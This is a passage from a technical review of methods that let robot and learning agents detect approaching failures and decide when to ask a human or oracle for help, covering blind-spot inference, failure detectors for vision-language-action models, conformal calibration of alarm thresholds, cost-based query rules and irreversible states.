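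An agent can also learn which kind of feedback to ask for. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies simulated robots that cause damage because their reward doesn't account for it, such as one that breaks vases on its way to a goal. The robot groups similar states and asks mostly about groups where recent answers contradicted its expectations. It then picks a feedback format, such as approval, correction or demonstration, based on how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to respond.

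Corrections reduced damage with the least feedback, in line with the earlier results in Flappy Bird. Demonstrations did less well alone. When the two were combined, demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in the vase task. A program again provided the answers, and Anand and Saisubramanian leave tests with people to future work. The problem is also easier than the ambulance's in one respect, because the robot can see the vase and whether it stands on carpet. It only has to learn that breaking the vase is bad, so it can correct its own policy and doesn't need to keep asking.

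### Blind spots or careless mistakes

An agent can act unacceptably without having a blind spot, for instance because of noise in its motors or too little training. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish such errors from those caused by blind spots. An observer who knows the true state and the best policy watches a person or machine make mistakes, and infers which features that person or machine cannot see.

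Their model describes the blind spots as a list **b** with one entry per feature, 1 if the actor can't observe it and 0 if it can. A second number, η, gives the share of actions that are random slips. For each combination, the model asks how well it would explain the recorded actions *a*<sub>i</sub> in the true states *s*<sub>i</sub>:

$$P(\mathbf{b}, \eta \mid D) \propto P(\mathbf{b})\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_{\hat{s}} P\big(\hat{s} \mid s_i \text{ seen through } \mathbf{b}\big)\; \pi^*(a_i \mid \hat{s}, \eta).$$

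Here *D* is the record of actions, and *ŝ* is the state the actor might believe it is in after filling in the missing features. The last factor is the probability of the recorded action if the actor plays the best policy for *ŝ* and slips with probability η. The model can distinguish blind spots from slips because a blind spot produces the same mistake whenever the hidden feature matters, while slips are scattered.

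The researchers tested the model on people in a mock kitchen, who studied a menu of three dishes for up to two minutes and then made 25 dishes from memory. Nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of the recorded actions were errors. Participants confused salt and sugar in 7 percent of actions, and forgetfulness and other slips caused errors in another 17 percent. The model had to identify which of 14 ingredient locations were hidden from the participant. With at most three hidden, there were 470 possible combinations. The model picked exactly the right one about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing.

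A version of the model that assumed a slip rate of only 1 percent did very poorly, because it had to attribute every careless mistake to another blind spot. The same risk applies when a person corrects a robot, because the blind-spot method then treats a single "unacceptable" label as proof. One mistaken button press permanently marks a safe observation as a blind spot. Blind spots and slips also need different remedies. Someone who can't tell salt from sugar needs labels on the jars, not more practice, whereas someone who forgets the recipe needs a reminder.

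## Detecting an approaching failure during execution

A blind-spot model needs an oracle's judgements from the real system, which a newly deployed agent may not have. The agent can still check for signs of approaching failure while it acts, using a *failure detector* that computes a score at every step and triggers a query to the oracle when the score passes a threshold. Designers have to choose what the score measures and how high to set the threshold.

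Most recent detectors monitor *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The best-known VLAs, such as OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub>, learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the detection results may not fully apply to policies trained in a simulator.

### Entropy and disagreement

Many policies assign a probability to each possible action. The *entropy* of these probabilities measures how undecided the policy is:

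$$H(o) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

When a car's policy chooses between driving on and pulling over, its entropy is 0.69 if each action has a probability of 50 percent and 0.06 if one has 99 percent. Entropy requires data only to set the threshold. But it misses every mistake that the policy makes confidently, and it raises false alarms when several actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

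KnowNo (Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses uncertainty to choose between a few written options. The survey *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains that KnowNo keeps a set of plausible actions and asks a person if there is more than one. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, picking up either one is plausible, so the robot asks. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) notes that this approach doesn't carry over directly to motor control. A VLA may produce a long string of *tokens*, small units of output, for one short movement, and errors often build up gradually along it.

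*Ensemble disagreement* compares the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The outputs tend to be similar where the networks had many training examples and to differ where they had few. MOReL, one of the methods in the survey, trains several models of the environment and marks a state-action pair as unknown when their predictions conflict. Training and running several networks takes more computation, and the method cannot detect errors that all of them share. For example, five driving networks trained without ambulances will probably all recommend driving on when one approaches.

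### Distance from the training data

A *novelty score* measures how far the current observation lies from familiar ones. Detectors usually compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a neural network describes an image. If *z* is the current embedding, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the familiar ones, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

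The covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where the familiar data varied little. Another method, *random network distillation*, trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar observations, so its error can serve as the score.

Novelty scores require recordings of normal operation but no examples of failure. They raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, and miss failures in familiar scenes, such as a grip that is a few millimetres off. For a policy trained in simulation, the reference recordings should come from successful real runs, because nearly every real image might look new compared with simulated ones.

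### Estimating the chance of success

Reinforcement learning often produces a *value function* alongside the policy, which estimates the expected return from the current observation. A sudden drop in this estimate can trigger a query to the oracle without any further training. But a value function learned in a simulator reflects the simulator's errors, so the car's estimate stays high as the ambulance approaches.

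Designers can instead train a classifier on real runs labelled as successes or failures. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains its classifier on the VLA's internal *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while producing an action. The classifier needs failed runs as well as successful ones, and it can miss kinds of failure that differ from those in its training data.

Wan and colleagues also describe *reachability* methods, which estimate whether any available action can still prevent a failure, so that a robot could intervene before it is too late. These methods need examples of observations that count as failures and a learned model that predicts what each action will do. They miss failures that the examples omit or the model mispredicts.

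### Changing plans and stalled tasks

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for policies that plan several actions at once. Agia and colleagues first published Sentinel in 2024. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out the first 8 and then plan another 16. The last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first 8 of the new one, so a monitor can compare them.

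A single pair of plans may differ by chance, for example if the policy could pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the two distributions of overlapping actions. It adds these distances up as the run goes on:

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D\big(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i\big)$$

Here *j* is the number of times the policy has replanned. The running total detects slight, persistent jitter that a threshold on each individual distance could miss. Setting the threshold on the total requires only successful runs.

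This score misses failures in which the policy acts consistently, such as placing an object in the wrong spot or standing still. To catch those, Sentinel gives a video of the run and a description of the task to a *vision-language model*, a general AI model that answers questions about images, and asks it whether the robot is making progress. The model needs no robot training data, but it can judge only what the video shows, and it responds slowly. Agia argues that a stalled robot can wait for an answer, but an erratic one can't. Together, the two monitors detected more than 97 percent of failures in simulated and real tasks.

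A simpler way to detect a lack of progress is to time the attempt. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt lasts longer than 95 percent of successful ones. The alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their trained monitor.

### Predicting what the next action will do

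A scene can look normal when the policy proposes a harmful action, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of both the current scene and the scene the proposed actions would produce.

The monitor's first network is trained to score camera images for risk. Every image from a successful run has a target of 0. In a failed run, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second network takes the current scene's embedding and the proposed actions, and predicts the embedding that will follow. The first network scores this prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

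To check that the prediction depended on the proposed actions, the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. *Balanced accuracy* fell from 0.76 to 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. This measure is the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag.

On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, the best or joint best of the methods tested. Predicting the consequences added 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needed for each decision. However, the monitor only recorded its alarms, so the trials don't show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent failures. ReAP also needs failed runs for training, and it misses consequences beyond its prediction horizon or out of the cameras' view.

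An early alarm is of little use if it is unreliable. In the simulated tests, Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty, gave its warning on π<sub>0</sub> after an average of 16 percent of the run, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. FIPER, which combines novelty with action uncertainty, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 on OpenVLA, but gave its warning after an average of 81 percent of the run. These averages count a missed failure as a warning at the end of the run.

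### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how high the score rises in successful runs. *Conformal prediction* uses past runs to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. For example, an operator might accept false alarms in at most 10 percent of successful runs.

1. The operator collects 50 successful runs that played no part in training the policy or the detector.
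2. For each run, the operator notes the highest score, since a run causes a false alarm if its peak passes the threshold.
3. The operator sorts the 50 peaks from smallest to largest.
4. With *n* runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the peak with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 51 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 45.9 \rceil = 46,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds the 46th smallest peak.

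This works because, if the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when all the peaks are ranked from lowest to highest. The run causes a false alarm only if its peak is in positions 47 to 51, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 percent. With the 45th peak as the threshold, the probability would be 6/51, or 11.8 percent, which is over the limit.

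The argument does not depend on how the score works, but it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with any of the calibration runs would not change the probabilities. The 9.8 percent is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the operator might have collected. In nine out of ten such sets, the true false-alarm rate will lie between about 4 and 17 percent. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs.

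A fixed threshold can be too lax for most of a run if the score normally rises at one moment, such as when the gripper closes. Many robot monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time, equal to the average score of successful runs at each step plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin from how far each successful run's score rises above the average.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet the same limit but catch only about 10 percent of failures. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches every failure. If one run in 1,000 fails and the detector catches it, the other 999 will produce about 98 false alarms.

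Combining monitors also changes the false alarm rate. ReAP calibrates its two risk scores separately and raises an alarm when either is too high. If each score has a 10 percent limit on false alarms, the combination can raise them in up to 20 percent of successful runs. Giving each score a 5 percent limit would lower the combined limit to 10 percent.

### A trained detector compared with an entropy threshold

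INSIGHT directly compares learning to detect trouble with setting a conformal threshold on entropy. Karli and colleagues trained a version of π<sub>0</sub> on demonstrations in a toy kitchen and recorded 160 runs of four tasks, including lifting a carrot. At each step, a person marked the robot as needing help if its proposed action wouldn't advance the task.

INSIGHT computes four measures of uncertainty for every token, including entropy. A small neural network uses the changes in these measures along the sequence to estimate whether the robot needs help. The comparison method reduces the entropy of the whole sequence to one number and applies a conformal threshold. Karli and colleagues calibrated the threshold on steps where the robot did need help, so it set a 20 percent limit on missed calls for help but no limit on false alarms.

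The researchers then repeated the test on 469 runs with moved or unfamiliar objects. In the table, *precision* is the share of alarms that were correct, and *recall* is the share of steps needing help that the method detected.

| Method | Conditions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT | Same as in training | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Entropy threshold | Same as in training | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
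| INSIGHT | Changed | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Entropy threshold | Changed | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Under familiar conditions, the trained detector did much better than the entropy threshold, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.45. The entropy threshold met its design target of finding at least 80 percent of the steps where the robot needed help, but only by raising many false alarms, because entropy separates those steps poorly from the rest. This is evidence against entropy as a score, but not against conformal prediction, which could also set a threshold for INSIGHT.

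INSIGHT lost its lead in the changed conditions. It still raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. The entropy threshold's recall fell to 75 percent, below the 80 percent it was designed for, because the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

INSIGHT's result also depended on step-by-step labels. When Karli and colleagues trained the detector only on labels of whether each run had succeeded, its F1 score for individual steps under familiar conditions fell to 0.29, lower than the entropy threshold's.

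### When the calibration runs don't match

Calibrating a detector in simulation breaks the guarantee in the same way. Suppose the peak scores of successful simulated runs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, which puts the 10 percent threshold at about 0.45. If noise from the real camera adds 0.1 to every score, successful real runs peak between 0.1 and 0.6, and 30 percent of them cause false alarms. If real scores are lower than simulated ones, false alarms become rarer but the detector misses more failures. Retraining the policy, moving the camera or changing the task can have similar effects, so operators should recalibrate after any of these changes.

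*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare a SAFE detector for such changes. It adds clutter or distracting objects to familiar scenes, rewords the instructions, and runs the policy again. It then adds the new runs to both the training and the calibration data of the detector. This makes the data more like what the robot may meet, but it doesn't restore the guarantee if the real changes are different.

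On a real robot arm, the added runs raised the average F1 score from 0.75 to 0.81 for one VLA and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. For the second VLA, however, a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the test runs failed and it would have caught them all. Such a detector would be useless for deciding when to ask, so F1 is a poor measure where failures are common. The scores for SAFE and SAFECAST are also averages over thresholds from strict to very lax, while an operator would use only one threshold.

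Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that a detector trained on simulated runs with these variations, then calibrated on physical runs, did better than one trained on physical runs alone. This approach suits sim-to-real work because a simulator can supply plenty of failures for learning a score, and setting the threshold takes far fewer successful real runs.

### Learning from failed runs without marking the failure

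Labeling a whole run as a success or failure takes little effort, but it doesn't show which steps went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, most of the actions in the failed run are good. A detector trained to treat every step of that run as a failure also learns to raise alarms during correct grasps.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a detector that looks for the step responsible. It examines the VLA's activations and gives each step *t* a score *s*<sub>t</sub>. During training, it compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one and incurs the penalty

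$$\max\Big(0,\ m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big).$$

The penalty is zero once the failed run's peak is higher than the other run's by at least the margin *m*. With a margin of 0.5, peaks of 0.9 and 0.2 give no penalty, while peaks of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.3. The peak can occur anywhere in the failed run. A second penalty pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it, so that the alarm persists.

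Park and colleagues compared many signals on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They used conformal prediction to set all the thresholds, with false-alarm limits between 15 and 25 percent.

| Signal | Balanced accuracy, familiar tasks | Balanced accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance from recorded runs | 0.67 | 0.51 |
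| Distance to the nearest recorded examples | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Inconsistency between successive actions | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| SAFE, best version | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Entropy did little better than guessing, and the Mahalanobis distance was useful only on familiar tasks. Detectors trained on failures did best on both familiar and new tasks. The inconsistency score is adapted from Sentinel's because this version of OpenVLA plans only one action at a time. A vision-language model that judged every frame scored 0.71 across familiar and new tasks and took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek scored 0.84 and took a thousandth of a second.

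On a physical robot, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.91 and 0.97 on two groups of new tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for the best version of SAFE. On one group of familiar tasks, SAFE scored slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.97.

These detectors output a number without indicating what is going wrong. Ahmed and colleagues try to explain the problem with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a policy's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They match features to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and keep a match only if it holds in new runs. Their monitor scores how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. If "closing next" is active while "near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

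In simulation, this sparse monitor worked about as well as one that used all the activations. On π<sub>0.5</sub>, a later version of π<sub>0</sub>, it gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 98.8 percent for the fuller monitor. It raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs, compared with 6 percent for the fuller monitor. The result did not carry over to a physical robot, where the sparse monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 70 percent of the time for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 60 percent for stacking cups. The margins of error for both figures include 50 percent, the rate expected by chance.

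The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little failure data to learn from. The best of several variants caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm. The explanations were less reliable, identifying the right kind of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases with OpenVLA and in 3 of the 8 stove cases that the researchers could check.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

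OpenVLA, the π<sub>0</sub> models and the diffusion policies that Sentinel monitored all learned by imitation, so results for policies trained by reinforcement learning could differ.

Conformal prediction applies without change because it needs only a score and a set of successful runs. Novelty scores, success classifiers and predictors such as ReAP use observations, actions and outcomes, which any policy produces. But designers would have to retrain them for each new policy and setting.

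Entropy may carry over less well to policies trained with reinforcement learning. Rewarding a policy for choosing the best action tends to make it more decisive, but many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for trying varied actions, so the policy's entropy partly reflects the size of that bonus. Sentinel's comparison of overlapping plans also can't be applied directly to a walking policy that outputs one action at a time.

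Reinforcement learning often supplies a value function that can help detect failures, and its simulator can produce thousands of failed runs that record exactly when each failure happened. A detector trained on these runs will recognize falls and dropped objects, but it won't recognize an ambulance if the simulator doesn't include one.

### When the policy is confidently wrong

A monitor that receives only the agent's observations can't detect a danger hidden by perceptual aliasing, as in the ambulance and van example. Wan and colleagues similarly criticise all scores based on a policy's own signals, because they measure whether a behaviour appears familiar or reliable based on those signals, not whether it succeeds.

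Conformal calibration can make a detector worse at catching failures. Suppose the detector cannot tell an ambulance from a white van, and a fifth of successful trips include a white van. Raising an alarm for every van would exceed a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, so calibration will set the threshold too high to raise an alarm for the ambulance.

A policy can be confident even when its internal activations contain evidence of failure. In tests on OpenVLA, the probabilities of its output tokens barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones, but detectors trained on its activations distinguished them well. If a driving policy's early layers still respond to flashing lights when its later layers do not, a detector trained on real failures could use the early layers' activations.

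A monitor can also have inputs that the policy lacks. ReAP scores camera images using features from a separate, general-purpose vision network instead of the policy's activations. On OpenVLA, the unmodified features scored slightly higher than SAFE on a measure that rewards early detection, and training them on failures improved the results further. A monitor with a microphone could distinguish an ambulance from a van by its siren, even if the driving policy couldn't use sound.

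These results support using monitors that learn from failures and have their own sensors, but they are indirect evidence about aliasing because none of the studies constructed pairs of situations that looked identical to the policy and required different actions. Many of the failures they tested, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, become visible as they happen.

If the monitor's inputs are identical, training on failures can only teach it the average risk. With enough labelled encounters, it would give every large white vehicle a risk of about one in a thousand. That is probably too low to trigger an alarm when the threshold depends only on false alarms, even though asking the oracle about each one is worthwhile in the running example.

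## Deciding when a query is worth its cost

A threshold that only limits false alarms doesn't account for the damage from a failure or the cost of a query. To decide when a query is worthwhile, designers have to put the risk of failure, the damage and the query cost on one scale.

### Comparing two expected losses

Suppose the agent's planned action has a probability *p* of causing a failure that loses *L* points. Acting alone then loses *pL* points on average. If the agent asks, it pays *c* for the query, and the attempt may still fail with probability *h*, because oracles make mistakes too. The expected loss is then *c* + *hL*. The agent should ask when

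$$pL > c + hL, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad (p - h)\,L > c.$$

With *L* = 500, *c* = 5 and *h* = 0.01, an agent that asks loses 10 points on average, 5 for the query and 5 from the oracle's failures. An agent that acts alone loses more than that when *p* exceeds 0.02. At *p* = 0.05, for example, it loses 25 points on average.

In general, the threshold is *h* + *c*/*L*. A failure that lost 5,000 points would lower the threshold to 0.011, and one that lost only 50 would raise it to 0.11. The threshold never drops below *h*, because an agent that fails less often than its oracle shouldn't ask even if a query loses no points.

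Designers can easily misjudge *h*, the chance that an attempt fails after a query, because it can differ greatly from the share of dangers that the oracle overlooks. A remote operator with awkward controls might damage something in 1 percent of takeovers, however safe the situation was. But if an oracle overlooks 1 percent of ambulances and does no other harm, *h* is a hundredth of *p*, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.02 to about 0.0101.

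The penalty for a query matters just as much for the white vehicles, of which one in a thousand is an ambulance. If the oracle is infallible and each query deducts 0.1 points, the threshold for asking is a probability of 0.0002, so the car should ask about every white vehicle. If each query deducts 5 points, the car would lose about 5,000 points to avoid one loss of 500, so it should drive on without asking.

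### When a score of 0.5 means 2 percent

The rule needs a calibrated probability, which many detectors don't produce. If designers balance the training data, as with the blind-spot model, the classifier's outputs are calibrated for a setting where half of all cases are dangerous.

Suppose that only 2 percent of real cases are dangerous. An output of 0.5 means that the observation is equally common among dangerous and safe cases. It therefore gives no reason to move away from the overall rate, and the probability of danger is 2 percent. For any output *s* and real share of dangerous cases π, Bayes' rule gives

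$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this correction with π = 0.02 and the costs above. Asking always costs 10 points on average.

| Classifier output | Real probability of failure | Expected loss if the agent acts alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.2 | Act |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 1.1 | Act |
| 0.50 | 2% | 10 | Either |
| 0.90 | 16% | 78 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 67% | 334 | Ask |

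An agent that compared the raw output with the 0.02 threshold would start asking for help when the real risk was about 1 in 2,400, and queries at that risk would lose almost 10 points on average.

The correction assumes that the classifier was accurate on the balanced data and that only the frequency of danger has changed, not what dangerous and safe cases look like. If the robot moves to a site where 5 percent of cases are dangerous, an output of 0.5 means a 5 percent chance of danger.

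Even an accurate probability of failure doesn't show whether help would improve the outcome. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studies this problem in software agents based on large language models, which an intervention can steer partway through a task. Its method, VoS, learns the value of intervening from several uncertainty signals. In 11 of 12 settings, VoS scored higher than all five methods that trigger interventions based on uncertainty.

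Steering every attempt helped one model on the AppWorld benchmark but lowered another's score by 9.9 points. Allowing VoS to steer almost every attempt also reduced its gain in 9 of the 12 settings. These interventions differ from a robot asking a person for help, but they illustrate how help can turn a success into a failure, which is why *h* belongs in the rule.

### Asking now or later

The basic rule treats each decision separately, but one answer can be useful for many steps. Suppose a warehouse robot can't tell whether the floor has been waxed, and each of its next 20 trips carries a 0.4 percent risk of a 500-point collision. The expected loss per trip is 2 points, less than the 5-point penalty for a query, so under the basic rule the robot would never ask. But if one answer prevents the risk on all 20 trips, it saves an expected 40 points.

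To account for this, designers can compare expected returns over the rest of the task. Let *V*<sub>ask</sub>(*s*) be the expected return, before paying for the query, if the agent asks in state *s* and then continues with its usual query policy. Let *V*<sub>act</sub>(*s*) be the expected return if it acts alone first. The agent should ask when

$$V_{\text{ask}}(s) - V_{\text{act}}(s) > c.$$

The second value includes the option of asking later. Waiting is often sensible, because many apparent problems disappear. Suppose an infallible oracle costs 5 points, and there is a 2 percent chance that a 500-point failure is developing, which will be obvious one step later. If the oracle could still prevent that failure with probability *r*, waiting costs on average

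$$0.02 \times \big(5 + (1-r) \times 500\big).$$

This is 1.1 points if *r* is 0.9, so the agent should wait. The two choices are equally good when *r* is 0.51, and below that the agent should ask now. A slow oracle lowers *r*, which favours asking earlier. Waiting is also less useful when the evidence arrives too late, as with the ambulance that looks like a van until it fails to get past.

### Spending a fixed number of queries

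Sometimes the number of queries is limited, for example because one operator has time for only a few calls per shift. Then using a query now means giving up what it could have saved later.

Suppose the agent has one query left, and each risky moment offers a saving between 0 and 20 points, with every amount equally likely. At the last risky moment, the agent should use the query for any saving at all, which averages 10 points. With two moments left, it should therefore ask now only if that saves more than 10. Half the time it does, with an average saving of 15, and otherwise the agent waits and saves 10 on average. The query is thus worth 12.5 points with two moments left, so 12.5 is the threshold with three left. Repeating the calculation gives a threshold of 17 points with ten moments left, so the threshold falls as the opportunities run out.

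Using a query raises the threshold because fewer queries remain. With two queries and ten moments left, the threshold is 15.1 points. If the agent uses a query, the threshold rises to 16.7 points for the next moment.

The threshold can also rise with time when there is no query budget. If the policy learns from the answers, early queries can improve more of its later decisions, so the agent should ask more readily at first. The loss from a failure may also shrink as the task nears its end. A robot that earns 1 point per minute and gets stuck for the rest of an eight-hour shift loses 480 points if it fails at the start, but only 10 if it fails ten minutes before the end. If the oracle is infallible and each query uses up 5 points, the robot should ask when the risk of getting stuck is about 1 percent at the start and 50 percent ten minutes before the end.

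### States with no way back

A robot arm that pushes an object off the table can't pick it up again, so it loses any further reward it could have earned with the object. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies such *irreversible* states in simulation. Its method, PAINT, teaches an agent to avoid these states and to call for a reset when it predicts that it has entered one.

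To discourage the agent from getting stuck, PAINT replaces the reward in irreversible states with one slightly below the worst ordinary reward, *R*<sub>min</sub> − ε. Since the agent can't leave, the penalty repeats forever, and the value of being stuck is

$$\frac{R_{\min} - \varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With *R*<sub>min</sub> = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value of being stuck is −10. PAINT uses this value directly in training, so the agent doesn't have to spend time stuck to learn it.

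The agent doesn't know beforehand which states are irreversible, so a person labels them when resetting it. For example, once an object falls off a table and the agent can't put it back, every later state in the recording is irreversible too. The person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels. In a simulated maze, 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 states.

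These labels train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when that probability falls below 50 percent for its current state. The agent needed 80 resets in one object-handling task and 124 in another, roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

In PAINT, the agent asks for help after the damage is done, which is reasonable in training, where someone can put the object back. On a real road or in an operating theatre, the agent has to ask beforehand. Designers could use a similar classifier to predict whether the next action leads to an irreversible state, then apply the cost rule, counting the remaining return as part of the loss. A threshold of 50 percent would be far too high in most cases. With a loss of 500 points and the other costs from the first example, the threshold should be 2 percent.

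### Acting, asking or learning

Different failures need different kinds of help. If a robot doesn't know which of two bins a person means, one short question is enough. If it can't insert a peg precisely, asking a question won't help, and someone has to take over or teach it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system designed to tell these cases apart.

The robot's policy, trained on demonstrations, proposes ten plans. A learned model of the environment predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes each prediction in words. A second vision-language model then estimates how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of plausible options, calibrated to include all the correct ones at least 85 percent of the time.

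- If the set contains one plan, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks which the person wants.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements and later trains on the corrections.

The model's raw estimates tend to be overconfident. Suppose someone says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten plans use the right-hand hole. A model that compares the plans directly favours the right-hand hole without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues prompt the model to first list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then judge the plans under each meaning. This gives "none of the above" some probability, because none of the plans would suit a left-handed person.

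The researchers compared the share of the robot's steps in which people intervened. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and decides when to step in. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests help when several copies of the policy disagree.

| Method | Placing a cup | Inserting a block | Simulated nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, ask or learn | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
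| EnsembleDAgger | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

A clarifying question counts as a single step of intervention in the figures, which favours systems that ask questions. But the figures also leave out the time a person spends watching the robot under HG-DAgger, which favours that method. Disagreement between policies is a poor reason to ask here, since policies can choose different ways to grasp a cup that all work.

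In the cup task, selecting plans with an uncalibrated model raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Calibrating the model and asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. With 20 trials per condition, this gain amounts to three trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 85 percent guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the plans would do.

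The system doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so it would treat two possible bins for a cup the same way as two possible places for a scalpel. The cost rule can cover this if the robot adds the cost of each kind of help to the expected loss that remains afterwards, then chooses the option with the smallest total. If both bins are equally likely and a wrong choice loses 10 points, acting without help loses 5 points on average, so a question that costs 1 point is worthwhile. A takeover that costs 20 points isn't, unless the robot learns enough from it to avoid later failures.

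### Why an agent can't learn some things without help

Rules for deciding when a query is worthwhile need risk estimates, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) examines whether an agent can start with no knowledge of its environment, make no ruinous mistakes and still need less help over time.

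The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell them apart beforehand, and it can't undo its choice. For every world in which the first action is right, there is another in which it is wrong, so any method of choosing has at least a 50 percent chance of failure in one of the two. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the expected loss in that world is about half of the available reward, however long the agent learns.

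Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent or that it can always return to earlier states. Some of it uses a performance measure that counts only the agent's choices from its current state. An agent trapped where all actions are equally bad gets a perfect score on that measure.

An agent that can safely do nothing sometimes doesn't need a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut let an agent either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward can fall only gradually as situations become less familiar. An agent that always starts by trying the policy can have an infinite expected loss, but one that tries it only near familiar situations can learn when to use it. If every situation is far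 from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will shrink to zero. The approach also requires an action that is certain to be harmless, and a car at motorway speed has none.

### A guarantee with a mentor

In the 2025 model, the agent faces a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and may include irreversible ones. It gets one attempt of *T* steps, with no resets. At each step it can ask a *mentor*, an oracle that shows the action it would take in the current state. The agent learns only from these answers and never observes a reward.

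Plaut and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the expected total reward of the mentor minus that of the agent when both start in the same state:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

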